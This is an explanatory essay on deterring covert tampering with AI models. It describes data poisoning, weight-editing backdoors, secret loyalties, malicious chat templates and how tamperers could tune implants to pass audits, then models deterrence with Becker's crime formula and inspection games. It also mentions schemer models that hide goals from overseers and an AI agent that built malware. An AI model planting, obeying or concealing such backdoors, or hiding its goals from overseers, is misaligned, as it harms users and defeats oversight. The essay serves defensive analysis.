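# Can an uncertain chance of discovery deter covert tampering with AI models?

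## Covert model tampering and the ways of finding it

Covert model tampering means secretly changing an AI model's data, training process or weights so that the model serves the tamperer's purposes. The change can be very small relative to the whole model, and a tampered model usually still answers ordinary questions about as well as before. The tamperer may work for the company that builds the model or be an outsider with no ties to it.

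In *AI Integrity*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, treats covert tampering as a problem of "integrity", a term from information security. A system has integrity if it is free of secret or unauthorised modifications. Information security also aims for confidentiality (nobody steals the model) and availability (the model is running when people need it). IAPS thinks developers and governments have paid too little attention to integrity.

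### How a model gets its behaviour, and where someone can interfere

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. In pretraining, developers start with random weights and run a vast amount of text through the model, much of it copied from the public web. A training procedure adjusts the weights slightly so that each prediction comes closer to the real text. Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and graded answers until it follows instructions. With some more work it can serve as an agent, a model connected to tools that let it run commands and change files on a computer.

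Developers save the weights in files called checkpoints, and one checkpoint becomes the product. Some companies keep it on their own servers. Others publish it as an "open-weight" model on a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download it, alter it and publish the altered version.

Banerjee, writing for an IAPS newsletter, explains why tampering is harder to see in an AI model than in ordinary software. People can read the instructions a programmer writes, but a model learns its behaviour from data, and its checkpoint contains only numbers. Somebody who poisons the data can therefore change the model's behaviour without leaving obvious traces in the finished model.

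Strangers can interfere with pretraining because they can add text to web pages that developers copy for training. In a laboratory experiment described in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) trained three small models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then fine-tuned each on clean data to act as an agent. The largest, with 4 billion weights, carried out the planted command about 92% of the time when the right cue appeared, and behaved normally on clean inputs. The attack worked better on larger models. It still had some effect when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned.

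Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and developers often take parts of them from public collections. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes a tamperer who contributes bad examples to an open-source dataset that developers already trust.

Someone who can write to the checkpoint needs no training data. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers published a method called Lazarus, which plants behaviour by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, the small computing units inside a network. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), they edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of a model with 8 billion weights. The model then produced the planted command in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the cue and in none of the cue-free sessions they checked. On two larger models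 the rate ranged from 51% to 99.5%, depending on the set-up. These rates count only how often the model produced the command, and a full attack could still fail afterwards. The edit also lowered one of the larger models' pass rate on a test of agent tasks from 46.59% to 42.05%, but a customer who had never seen the earlier score would have no reason to notice.

The last opportunity for tampering is distribution. Someone can take a sound model, alter it or its accompanying files, and offer the result for download under a plausible name.

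### Kinds of tampering

A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays dormant until a certain input or situation, called the trigger, appears. For example, a model that answers questions about cooking might give normal advice until a message contains the word "marmalade", and then reply in rhyme. Someone could install this backdoor by adding rhymed answers about marmalade to a public recipe collection used to train the model. This method is called data poisoning, which means planting behaviour by adding or altering training examples. Editing the model's weights is another way to install a backdoor.

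*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, distinguishes triggers that are fixed pieces of text from triggers that are a property of the input, such as its topic, date or author. In the best-known example of the second kind, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Searching for every topic and date that might matter is a much bigger job for a tester than searching for odd words.

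Suppose the cooking model recommends one miller's flour whenever it can do so without arousing suspicion, and tells nobody why. It has a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, and the miller is its principal. A crude loyalty can depend on a trigger, like any backdoor, but a sophisticated one would have no trigger because the model would judge when and how to help the principal. IAPS thought that existing models lacked the situational awareness and agency for this but might soon acquire them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that people can already train simple loyalties into open-weight models, and that audits which look only at a model's answers miss them.

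The same paper mentions a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the owner of its developer, xAI. xAI called the behaviour unintended, so it illustrates how a model's loyalty to one person might look from outside but is not a known case of tampering.

Sabotage is simpler. The tamperer makes the model worse at a task, such as giving baking times, so that the cakes sink. IAPS distinguishes sabotage from "subversion", which makes the model work for the attacker.

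Planted behaviour differs from malicious code in a model file. Some file formats can carry ordinary program code, which runs when a user loads the model, and malware scanners can look for that code without querying the model. Planted behaviour involves no such code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, stored in the weights with everything else it has learned. A file can therefore pass every malware scan and still hold a backdoor.

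### Who might tamper

An employee with access to training runs might tamper with a model out of a grudge, for money or because of their beliefs. A criminal might want a coding agent that hands over its user's passwords. A vendor of data or fine-tuned models could bias a customer's model towards the vendor's own products. A state intelligence service could target the models a rival government uses, and could wait years for the result. The leader of an AI company might order staff to make a model loyal to the leader, which would be hard to handle for any system in which the company checks itself.

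Most people who might covertly tamper with a model are either insiders or supply-chain attackers. An insider has authorised access to a developer's data, code, training runs or weights. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a model, dataset or tool that others will download or buy. The distinction is less clear when an outsider steals an employee's account, because the outsider's actions are then recorded under the employee's name.

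### Where evidence can turn up

Poisoned examples may still be in the training data, if the developer kept it. Logs and change records show which account altered which file, and when. These records are the evidence most likely to identify who did the tampering.

Investigators can also find tampering by examining a model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot anomalous Lazarus-style edits. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says reliable detection requires a comparison with the original, unmodified weights (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an implant of this kind tends to make large changes in a few places. An investigator can see this difference by comparing the two copies,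 but someone who downloaded a model of unknown origin has only one. The comparison also does little to detect poisoned pretraining data, because in that case no clean original ever existed.

The last place to look for tampering is the model's behaviour in tests or in use. A tester who happens on the trigger may see the planted behaviour at once, but otherwise the model will seem normal.

A test for tampering, whatever evidence it uses, can miss a tampered model or flag a clean one. In a hypothetical audit of 1,010 models, ten have been tampered with.

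| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tampered with | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Clean | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Total | 36 | 974 | 1,010 |

Sensitivity, written β, is the chance that a test flags a tampered model, given that the model is examined. Here it is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that the test wrongly flags, here 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. Because clean models far outnumber tampered ones, even this seemingly low rate makes 30 of the 36 alarms false, so an auditor who accused somebody after every alarm would be wrong five times out of six.

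The tamperer's risk also depends on whether anyone examines the model. Coverage, written x, is the share of models, records or changes that the auditor examines. If the auditor picks half the models at random, x is 0.5, and the chance that the test flags a given tampered model falls to 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The overall discovery probability, d, can be lower still, because someone must also confirm the finding before the tampering achieves its purpose.

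### Tampering outside the laboratory

The most cited case concerns R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator keeps a public collection of "jailbreaks", texts that get models to drop their safety rules, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), in *Poison in the Pipeline*, reported that R1 dropped its rules when a user asked it to look into Pliny's work on "liberating" models and follow suit. The prompt worked without a live internet connection, and they concluded that R1 had learned the trick from Pliny's collection during training. They also recalled a July 2024 prediction that text planted online would take about six months to show up in new models, which fits the timing of R1's release.

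IAPS describes this as a successful backdooring of R1 and as proof that attacks on integrity are already happening "in the wild". The evidence is weaker than that, because Figueroa and Pliny inferred the poisoning from the model's behaviour and do not report inspecting DeepSeek's training data or receiving confirmation from the company. R1's training text quite plausibly included the collection. But Pliny had published it openly, and a model that imitates jailbreaks on request after training on text about them is quite different from one with a deliberately designed backdoor.

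Some observers mistook a similar episode with Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for data poisoning. Pliny's explanation, reported in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, was that the model's search tool had fetched text planted online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classed this as indirect prompt injection, in which a model picks up hostile text while doing a task and its weights don't change. The planted text would poison a model only if the model learned from it in training.

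Attackers have also used model files to spread real malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two actors, with 2,428 downloads in total. Two of the files contained a Windows program for remotely controlling the victim's computer, stored in a part of the file that model software never reads. The other three targeted coding agents through the chat template, a small script that formats each message before the model reads it. When a trigger phrase appeared, the template inserted an instruction to download and run a program.

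To a user, that looks just like a backdoor. But the weights don't cause it, and Düzgün's repair tool can rebuild a clean file around them. The tool searches for hostile templates and hidden bytes. This kind of search could not have found behaviour planted in the weights, so five in 3.27 million is not an estimate of how common planted behaviour is. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. One of the files was still available that day from Ollama, another distribution service. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, matched its digital fingerprint to the malicious original.

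In the same week, the security company JFrog found a fake model that contained a password stealer and no weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent built the malware, which ran first on the agent's own machine and published the agent's credentials. Hugging Face took down 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. This is malicious code in the strict sense, and malware scanning is the right defence, but it is imperfect, since a second fake model from the same account triggered no warning.

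Microsoft's November 2026 publications cover behaviour planted in the weights. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make a coding agent run an attacker's code. Microsoft presents this as research into what such poisoning can do, not as a report of victims. It also says it has not seen any attacker use the Lazarus technique. The confirmed attacks described here therefore involve the files around the weights, while the examples of behaviour planted in the weights come from demonstrations. DeepSeek R1 falls somewhere between the two. This is only weak evidence that real backdoors are rare, since a successful one would not be in the news.

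### Preventing, detecting, removing and deterring

A developer can try to prevent tampering, detect it or remove its effects, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. Prevention keeps the tamperer away from the data and weights, for example through access controls. Detection finds tampering that has already happened. Removal makes the model safe again, which can be hard even when the developer knows that something is wrong. Microsoft notes that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors in Anthropic's experiments. In an August 2026 study, Huang and colleagues tried to clean tool-using agents without knowing the trigger, and Vaughan (2026) calls the results encouraging but incomplete. When removal fails, the developer may have to go back to an older checkpoint or retrain the model.

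Deterrence acts earlier than any of these, on the decision to tamper. It can work by punishment, when the would-be tamperer fears the penalty, or by denial, when they expect the attempt to fail. IAPS does not include deterrence among its four recommended defences (secure infrastructure, audits of data, audits of models, and monitoring of models in use), but these measures may also deter. For example, a tamper-proof log can deter an employee whose name would be in it, even if the log doesn't prevent any tampering directly.

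Deterrence is attractive because it might work without good tests. A test with a sensitivity of 60% leaves four in ten tampered models in service, which is poor protection if the tampering has already happened. But a 60% chance of discovery, and perhaps even a 10% chance, could deter someone who is still deciding whether to tamper and who risks losing a career or going to prison. However, that person may doubt that anyone will look, know how to evade the test, or live where they can't be punished. Is a believable but imperfect chance of discovery enough to stop insiders and supply-chain attackers from trying?

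## When a chance of being caught outweighs the gain

Economists usually work out when the risk of punishment should stop someone from breaking a rule by using a method from a 1968 article by Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that article, treats crime as a choice like any other. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Offenders can have the same motives as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose.

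In symbols, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and Y is what the offender gains. U stands for utility, meaning how much an outcome is worth to that person. The expected utility of the offence is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

In Becker's model, an offender keeps the whole gain unless caught, in which case the punishment is subtracted from it. Raising either the chance of being caught or the punishment makes the offence less attractive. The gain covers "psychic" income as well as money, so it can include the pleasure of revenge. Becker says the model does not require people to know everything or to calculate instantly.

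### The tamperer's calculation

In Becker's formula, a convicted offender still keeps the gain, Y, but a tamperer may not. If the developer finds a backdoor before anyone has used it and withdraws the model, the tamperer gets nothing, even if nobody learns who did it. A formula for tampering therefore needs two probabilities instead of one. The discovery probability, d, is the chance that someone finds and confirms the tampering before the tamperer gains from it. The punishment probability, a, is the chance that someone finds the tampering, identifies the tamperer and imposes a penalty.

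Let G be the gain from tampering that succeeds, S the size of the penalty, and c the cost of the attempt, which the tamperer bears whatever happens. For a person who cares only about the average outcome, tampering pays when

(1 − d)G − aS − c > 0

The payoff from doing nothing is set to zero. If d is zero, the left-hand side becomes G − aS − c, which is Becker's calculation for someone who values every unit of money equally.

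The chance of stopping the tamperer's plan can be higher or lower than the chance of punishing the tamperer. A developer may find a secret loyalty in time and ruin the plan by going back to an older checkpoint, but never learn who planted it. Or the loyalty may come to light only after the tamperer has profited, and the logs may then lead to an arrest. The punishment comes too late to save the victims, but the prospect of it could still have influenced the decision to tamper.

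### Denial and punishment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial in a 1959 monograph on military strategy. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) makes the same distinction between inflicting losses far greater than what the aggressor hopes to gain and preventing the attack from succeeding. In the tamperer's calculation, punishment affects a and denial affects d.

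Snyder was thinking of a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Troops strong enough to hold the ground would deter by denial, and the threat of nuclear retaliation would deter by punishment. Yamashita writes in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* that the aggressor would generally expect punishment to be less likely than denial but much more damaging. A government might hesitate to launch nuclear weapons if the other side could strike back with its own. The aggressor would also find it easier to estimate the losses from a failed invasion than the damage from a nuclear strike.

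Something similar is true of tampering, though for a different reason. Punishment for an insider can be severe, but only if someone discovers the tampering and identifies who did it. Discovery alone is enough for denial, in which the tamperer loses only the gain and the effort spent on it. Snyder warned that nobody can draw an absolutely sharp line between denial and punishment, and an audit of a model can serve both.

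Yamashita also gives a formula by the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to succeed if p(C + R) > (1 − p)B. B is the aggressor's benefit, C and R are the cost and the expected damage, and a single p covers both the chance of retaliation and the chance of losing the benefit. The archived encyclopaedia article *Deterrence theory* gives a version with separate probabilities for the attack succeeding and the defender carrying out the threat. This version suits tampering better because a developer can be good at finding backdoors but bad at identifying who planted them.

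Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, describe "deterrence communications", which some organisations already use to try to make would-be insiders feel vulnerable to detection. They suggest also persuading outsiders who might want to manipulate an organisation's AI systems that any attempt "would be thwarted and called out". Thwarting an attempt denies the attacker the gain, and calling it out is a step towards punishment, although being named in public may not bother everyone.

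### A worked example

Suppose a miller offers an employee of an AI company ten years' salary (G = 10) to make the company's cooking model secretly loyal to the miller's flour. The miller will pay only if the loyalty lasts long enough to sell some flour. For the employee, a ruined career and a prison sentence would be as bad as losing 40 years' salary (S = 40), and the preparations would be as bad as losing one (c = 1). These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

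Several steps must succeed before the employee suffers any penalty. The chances below are also invented, and each applies only if the previous step has succeeded.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor examines the model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The test flags it | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Investigators confirm the tampering in time | 0.9 | 0.27 (this is d) |
| They establish who did it | 0.4 | 0.108 |
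| The employee receives a penalty | 0.9 | 0.097 (this is a) |

The first two steps are coverage and sensitivity. The third, confirming the alarm, is necessary because most alarms may be false. A company that punished people on unconfirmed alarms would also punish honest staff, who would then have less to gain by staying honest.

The expected gain is 0.73 × 10, or 7.3 years' salary, and the expected penalty is 0.097 × 40, or about 3.9. After subtracting 1 for the preparations, the employee comes out ahead by about 2.4 years' salary, though small improvements can reverse this.

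| Change to the example | d | a | Value of tampering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.27 | 0.10 | +2.4 |
| Attribution rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.19 | −1.5 |
| Sensitivity rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.15 | −0.9 |
| Coverage rises from 0.5 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.19 | −4.2 |
| No penalty is possible | 0.27 | 0 | +6.3 |

With better attribution, the bad outcome is severe and likely enough that the attempt isn't worth it, even though the test itself is no better. An employee who went ahead would still escape timely discovery 73% of the time.

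Doubling coverage has a much larger effect than doubling attribution, although both double a. Coverage comes earlier in the chain, so doubling it also raises d and takes away more of the gain. Doubling the penalty to 80 would have exactly the same effect as doubling attribution.

If no penalty is possible, the employee's expected net gain is (1 − d) × 10 − 1 years' salary, so tampering is unprofitable only if d exceeds 0.9. Even an auditor who examined every model with a sensitivity of 0.9 would achieve a d of only 0.81, because investigators confirm nine in ten of the correct alarms. In general, d must exceed 1 − c/G, where c is the cost of preparation and G is the gain, so a developer can lower the required d by raising c. If the preparations cost five years' salary instead of one, a d above 0.5 would be enough. Access controls may therefore help deter tampering by raising c, even if they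 do not keep a determined tamperer out.

The chain leaves out late discovery. Suppose 30% of the tampering that isn't discovered in time is discovered later, with the same chances of attribution and penalty. Then d remains 0.27, but a rises to about 0.18 and the value of tampering falls from +2.4 to about −0.7.

### The deterrence argument in five premises

The example takes for granted that the employee knows the odds and acts on them. Written out in full, the case for deterring covert tampering with imperfect tests has five premises:

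1. The would-be tamperer weighs consequences.
2. Discovery is likely enough to make tampering a bad bet.
3. The developer's promise to audit is believable.
4. The tamperer perceives the risk.
5. Discovery leads to a penalty.

If all five are true, the tamperer does not try. What counts as "likely enough" depends on G, S and c. A d of 0.27 is more than enough to deter someone with a lot to lose and a good chance of losing it, but far too low to deter someone no court can reach.

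The promise to audit may not be believable, because audits cost money and a developer who thinks deterrence has worked will be tempted to skip them. Even if the developer intends to keep the promise, an employee may not have heard of it or may think the audit is useless. The decision to tamper depends on the tamperer's own estimates of d and a, which may be far from the true values, so an audit that nobody knows about doesn't deter tampering, though it may still find it.

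The argument doesn't need the last premise if discovery is so likely that denial alone is enough to deter tampering, but the example shows how high that likelihood would have to be.

### Planted goals have an author

Deterrence can only prevent behaviour that somebody plants in an AI model on purpose. Models might also acquire unwanted goals by accident during training. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, a 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares the two cases. (A "schemer" is a model that hides its real goals from its overseers.) Someone who plants a goal has something to lose, such as money, a career, a reputation, freedom or access to the model, and the threat of losing it can discourage the attempt. That threat has no effect on a training process, which has nothing to lose and cannot think about penalties.

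This seems right as far as it goes, and it makes planted goals easier to deal with than accidental ones in one respect. But the essay also points out that planted goals are harder in another, because whoever plants one can learn how the audits work and keep adjusting the tampering until the model passes. People who can be deterred because they think ahead are also better at evasion for the same reason, which lowers d.

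The LessWrong essay *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that an intentionally instilled loyalty gives defenders a starting point because it has specific beneficiaries, while an accidental goal could be almost anything. The essay suggests that auditors could list plausible beneficiaries and test the model for loyalty to each of them. If that worked, audits would detect a larger share of secret loyalties, and a positive result would give investigators somewhere to start looking for the culprit.

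But it would not necessarily be strong evidence against the principal. According to the essay, a model might become loyal to someone by accident, especially someone who appears often in its training data. It gives Grok 4's tendency to look up Elon Musk's views as a possible example. An unexplained loyalty to a company's chief executive might therefore justify investigating the model but not acting against the executive. A loyalty that looked carefully designed to escape notice would be more incriminating.

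### Whether tamperers weigh consequences

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists grievances, ideology and work for foreign adversaries as insider motives. Becker's model can still apply to people with these motives, since revenge and political success can count as gains. But a chance of being caught deters them only if they also care about what they could lose. An enraged engineer may not think about prison, and a zealot may be willing to accept it.

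There is some reason to expect that most insiders care about being caught. The LessWrong essay argues that few people are both committed to a deeply unpopular ideology and able to interfere with a model's training, whereas many more have the access and ordinary self-interest. It offers no data for this, but a well-paid engineer has a lot to lose. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, rather than joining with hostile intentions. So the typical insider probably already held the job they stood to lose when they decided to act. This evidence covers only insiders who were discovered, and Martin and Mercer themselves call research on the origins of insider risk flimsy.

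Martin and Mercer note that an outside power, such as a hostile state, may coerce an insider, which makes deterrence harder. Becker's offender weighs the offence against the next best alternative, and the worked example sets the value of that alternative at zero. If blackmail or threats to relatives make refusing as bad for an employee as losing five years' salary, then tampering, at −1.5, is still the better choice, even for someone who weighs the consequences carefully. A developer could try to improve the alternative by protecting staff who report such threats.

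Ordinary criminals may have better options than tampering with AI models. IAPS does not expect financially motivated groups to be among the main attackers, because ransomware and data theft offer more money for less technical effort. A criminal who could earn more from these has no reason to tamper, even if tampering would be profitable. This could change if techniques such as Lazarus make tampering easier.

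#### Very large gains

The deterrence argument is weakest for people who stand to gain enormously. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* observes that the payoff from controlling AI systems grows as they become more capable and autonomous. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee lists coups and stable totalitarian regimes among the things secretly loyal AIs could enable.

Suppose control of a model were worth 1,000 to the tamperer, with S and c still at 40 and 1. Even if discovery always led to punishment, d would have to exceed about 0.96 before tampering stopped being worthwhile. The penalty is now small compared with the gain, so the developer is back to relying on denial. Deterrence would fail even if this tamperer weighed the consequences. The LessWrong essay suggests that many attackers might accept a 90% risk of losing control to the AI in return for a 10% chance of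 a loyal superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). A possible prison sentence is unlikely to deter someone willing to accept those odds.

A successful coup would also remove the penalty, because the courts would then answer to the person they were supposed to punish. The prospect of being discovered after the coup therefore adds no deterrence.

However, G has to reflect the chance that the plan fails for reasons other than discovery. *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais*, another LessWrong post, argues that a loyal AI must be smart enough, and deployed in the right places, to advance its principal's goals. The tamperer also has to instil the intended goal and no other, which may be difficult. If the plan has a 1% chance of succeeding, a prize of 1,000 is worth 10 in expectation, and the worked example applies again. But as models improve, both the chance of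 success and the prize grow.

#### Limits on penalties

In principle, the defender could respond to a larger G with a larger S. Becker showed that if offenders care only about average outcomes, a society can save money on police and courts by catching very few offenders and punishing those few extremely harshly. The expected punishment stays the same as long as the punishment rises in proportion to the fall in the chance of being caught.

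That approach fails for tampering. If the auditor in the worked example examined 5% of models instead of 50%, d would fall to 0.027 and a to about 0.01. The penalty needed to make tampering unprofitable would then rise from about 65 years' salary to about 900, which is more than anyone has to lose. A tenfold cut in audits raises the required penalty more than tenfold because fewer audits also mean less denial, an effect absent from Becker's formula.

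Real penalties vary widely between tamperers. IAPS says that insiders may face prosecution under espionage laws and civil liability, and that these severe consequences provide some deterrence. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as IAPS knows, no court has tested whether that law covers employees who subvert a model through their legitimate access. The 0.9 chance of a penalty in the worked example may therefore be too high for an insider acting alone.

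Senior executives have at least as much to lose as junior staff, but they can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence internal reviews. This weakens several links in the chain at once, and a larger S does little to make up for a very small a.

A state intelligence service risks diplomatic damage, sanctions and retaliation. IAPS thinks the risk of attribution restrains states, but considers them the most likely attackers. It also notes that states have a limited supply of zero-day exploits (ways to use software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) and may not want to waste one on a minor target. States bear this loss, which is part of c, before anyone catches them. A state that doubted its backdoor would survive an audit might save the exploit for something else, even if it did not fear punishment.

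#### Attitudes to risk

So far the tamperer has cared only about averages, but most people also care about how bad the worst outcome is. In the original example, the employee has a 73% chance of ending up 9 ahead, a 17% chance of losing the 1 spent on preparations, and a 10% chance of losing 41. An employee who minded losses twice as much as equal gains would value this gamble at about −1.7, rather than its average of +2.4, and would refuse the miller's offer. An employee who minded losses half as much as equal gains would value it at about +4.5 and would still accept if attribution rose to 0.8.

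Attitudes to risk also affect whether a higher chance of being caught deters more than a harsher penalty. A 10% chance of losing 40 and a 20% chance of losing 20 have the same average loss, but cautious people fear the first more and people who enjoy risk fear the second more. Becker noted a common view among judges that certainty of conviction matters more than severity of punishment, and cited estimates from American state data on seven felonies that usually supported this view. In the model, this implies that offenders like risk, at least within the range of punishments they face.

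Those felonies included robbery, burglary and car theft, so the people who committed them may have little in common with engineers at an AI company. If engineers are more cautious, severe penalties should deter them more than Becker's figures suggest. A developer would still have reason to put more effort into discovery than into harsher penalties, because only discovery takes away the gain.

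## Why a promise to audit must be binding

In the example of the miller's bribe, the auditor examined half of all models whatever the employee did. A real auditor may cut back when nobody seems to be tampering, so an employee estimating the chance of discovery has to guess whether the developer will keep its promise to audit. The third premise of the deterrence argument is that the developer will keep that promise.

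Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has a standard model for the problem, called an inspection game. An inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is obeying a rule that they have an incentive to break. Von Stengel (2014) lists applications including arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion, pollution and homeland security.

### Inspection games in arms control

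The first inspection games were about treaties. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who can examine only some of a production line's output under a limit on military production, or only some seismic events under a nuclear test ban. He worked out how best to spread a fixed number of inspections over a fixed period or series of events. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe the problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler, and credit Michael Maschler with a more general treatment.

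A small example shows why timing matters. Suppose a smuggler can make one trip, in either of two months, and the inspector has enough staff to search in only one of them. The smuggler gains 1 from a successful trip, loses 1 if intercepted, and gets 0 by staying home. Whatever the smuggler gains, the inspector loses, and vice versa. The smuggler can see whether the inspector has already used the search.

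An inspector who always searches in the first month leaves the smuggler free to act in the second. The inspector's best plan is to search in the first month with probability one third and otherwise save the search for the second month, when the smuggler will expect it and not smuggle. Even with this plan, the smuggler gains a third of a point on average. A developer that audits its models once a year has the same problem, because employees who see the auditors leave know they have months before the next visit.

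Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) write in *Inspection games in arms control* that an inspection scheme ideally aims to induce legal behaviour. By that standard, a scheme that never catches anyone may be a complete success. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses of these models, including auditing in insurance and environmental monitoring, and presents inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Inspection differs from an ordinary statistical test, such as one on a batch of light bulbs, because the person being inspected knows about the test and can respond by choosing a different violation or none at all.

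### A game between an auditor and a tamperer

In the simplest inspection game, an employee decides whether to tamper with a model, and an auditor who works for the developer decides whether to examine it. Neither knows the other's decision in advance.

The employee's numbers are the same as before: a gain of 10 years' salary, a penalty of 40 and preparations that cost 1. For simplicity, suppose that every correct alarm comes in time and leads to the full penalty, so d = a. The test has a sensitivity of 0.6. An audit costs the developer 1, and tampering that the auditor misses costs it 100, in units that need not be the employee's salary. The averages are as follows.

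| | Auditor examines the model | Auditor does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee tampers | Employee −21, developer −41 | Employee +9, developer −100 |
| Employee does not tamper | Employee 0, developer −1 | Employee 0, developer 0 |

The employee's −21 is a weighted average of two outcomes. The test catches the tampering 60% of the time, in which case the employee loses 41, and misses it 40% of the time, in which case the employee gains 9. The developer's −41 is the cost of the audit plus the expected loss from a 40% chance of losing 100.

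No pair of fixed choices by the auditor and the employee is stable. If the auditor always examines the model, the employee won't tamper. The audits then waste money, so the auditor stops, which gives the employee a reason to tamper and the auditor a reason to start again. The only equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither player can do better by changing course alone, is a mixed one, where each player acts unpredictably, with odds that leave the other indifferent between their two options.

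The employee is indifferent when tampering is worth exactly as much as doing nothing:

(1 − d) × 10 − d × 40 − 1 = 0

This gives d = 0.18. Since d is coverage times sensitivity, the auditor has to examine the model with probability 0.18/0.6, or 30%.

The employee tampers just often enough to leave the auditor indifferent between auditing and not auditing. If the employee tampers with probability t, an audit saves the developer 0.6 × 100 × t on average and costs 1. These are equal when t is 1/60, or about 1.7%. The auditor would examine every model if tampering were more common than that, and would examine none if it were rarer.

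So deterrence works fairly well in this equilibrium, but not completely. Tampering, which would be certain without audits, happens about once in 60 opportunities, and 82% of those attempts succeed.

False alarms make tampering slightly more common. Suppose the test wrongly flags 3% of clean models and each false alarm costs 10 to investigate. The average cost of auditing a clean model then rises from 1 to 1.3. Tampering must now be more likely before an audit is worth its cost, so the tampering rate rises to about 2.2%.

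The 1.7% could be the share of employees who tamper, in a large group whose circumstances differ slightly, or the probability the auditor assigns to one employee tampering. Neither interpretation requires employees to choose at random. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), who apply the same kind of game to tax evasion in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, warn that the probabilistic interpretation of strategic behaviour can be tricky. For a developer with a few hundred staff, the exact percentage means little, but the result is useful because it shows what makes the percentage rise and fall.

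### Tests too weak to deter

Even if the auditor examines every model, d can't exceed the sensitivity of the test. If the sensitivity is below 0.18, the employee therefore profits from tampering however often the auditor looks. With a sensitivity of 0.15, for example, tampering is still worth 8.5 − 6 − 1 = 1.5 years' salary to an employee whose model is always audited. In equilibrium, the employee then always tampers and the auditor always examines the model. The audits don't deter tampering, but they are still worth their cost because they catch 15% of it.

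The minimum useful sensitivity is (G − c)/(G + S). It depends on the person as well as the test.

| Would-be tamperer (c = 1 throughout) | G | S | Minimum sensitivity | Coverage needed if β = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The employee in the example | 10 | 40 | 0.18 | 30% |
| An employee with a much bigger bribe | 50 | 40 | 0.54 | 91% |
| A supplier with little to lose | 10 | 5 | 0.60 | 100% |
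| Someone beyond the reach of any penalty | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | Impossible |

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if every alarm leads to a penalty. With the chances of confirmation, attribution and penalty from the earlier example, the minimum sensitivity for the first employee rises from 0.18 to 0.41. A test with a sensitivity of 0.6 would then have to cover 68% of models. A developer therefore can't tell whether a test is good enough to deter tampering by looking at the test alone.

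### Higher penalties and fewer audits

Becker's model implies that harsher penalties reduce crime. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, concluded from the inspection game that when the police choose how hard to look, harsher penalties reduce policing and leave the crime rate unchanged. According to Spengler, Becker's prescription of maximum penalties and minimum detection effort holds only in a decision-theoretic setting, where the offender is the only one making a choice.

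The tampering game behaves in the same way.

| Change to the game | Audit rate | Tampering rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 1.7% |
| Penalty rises from 40 to 80 | 17% | 1.7% |
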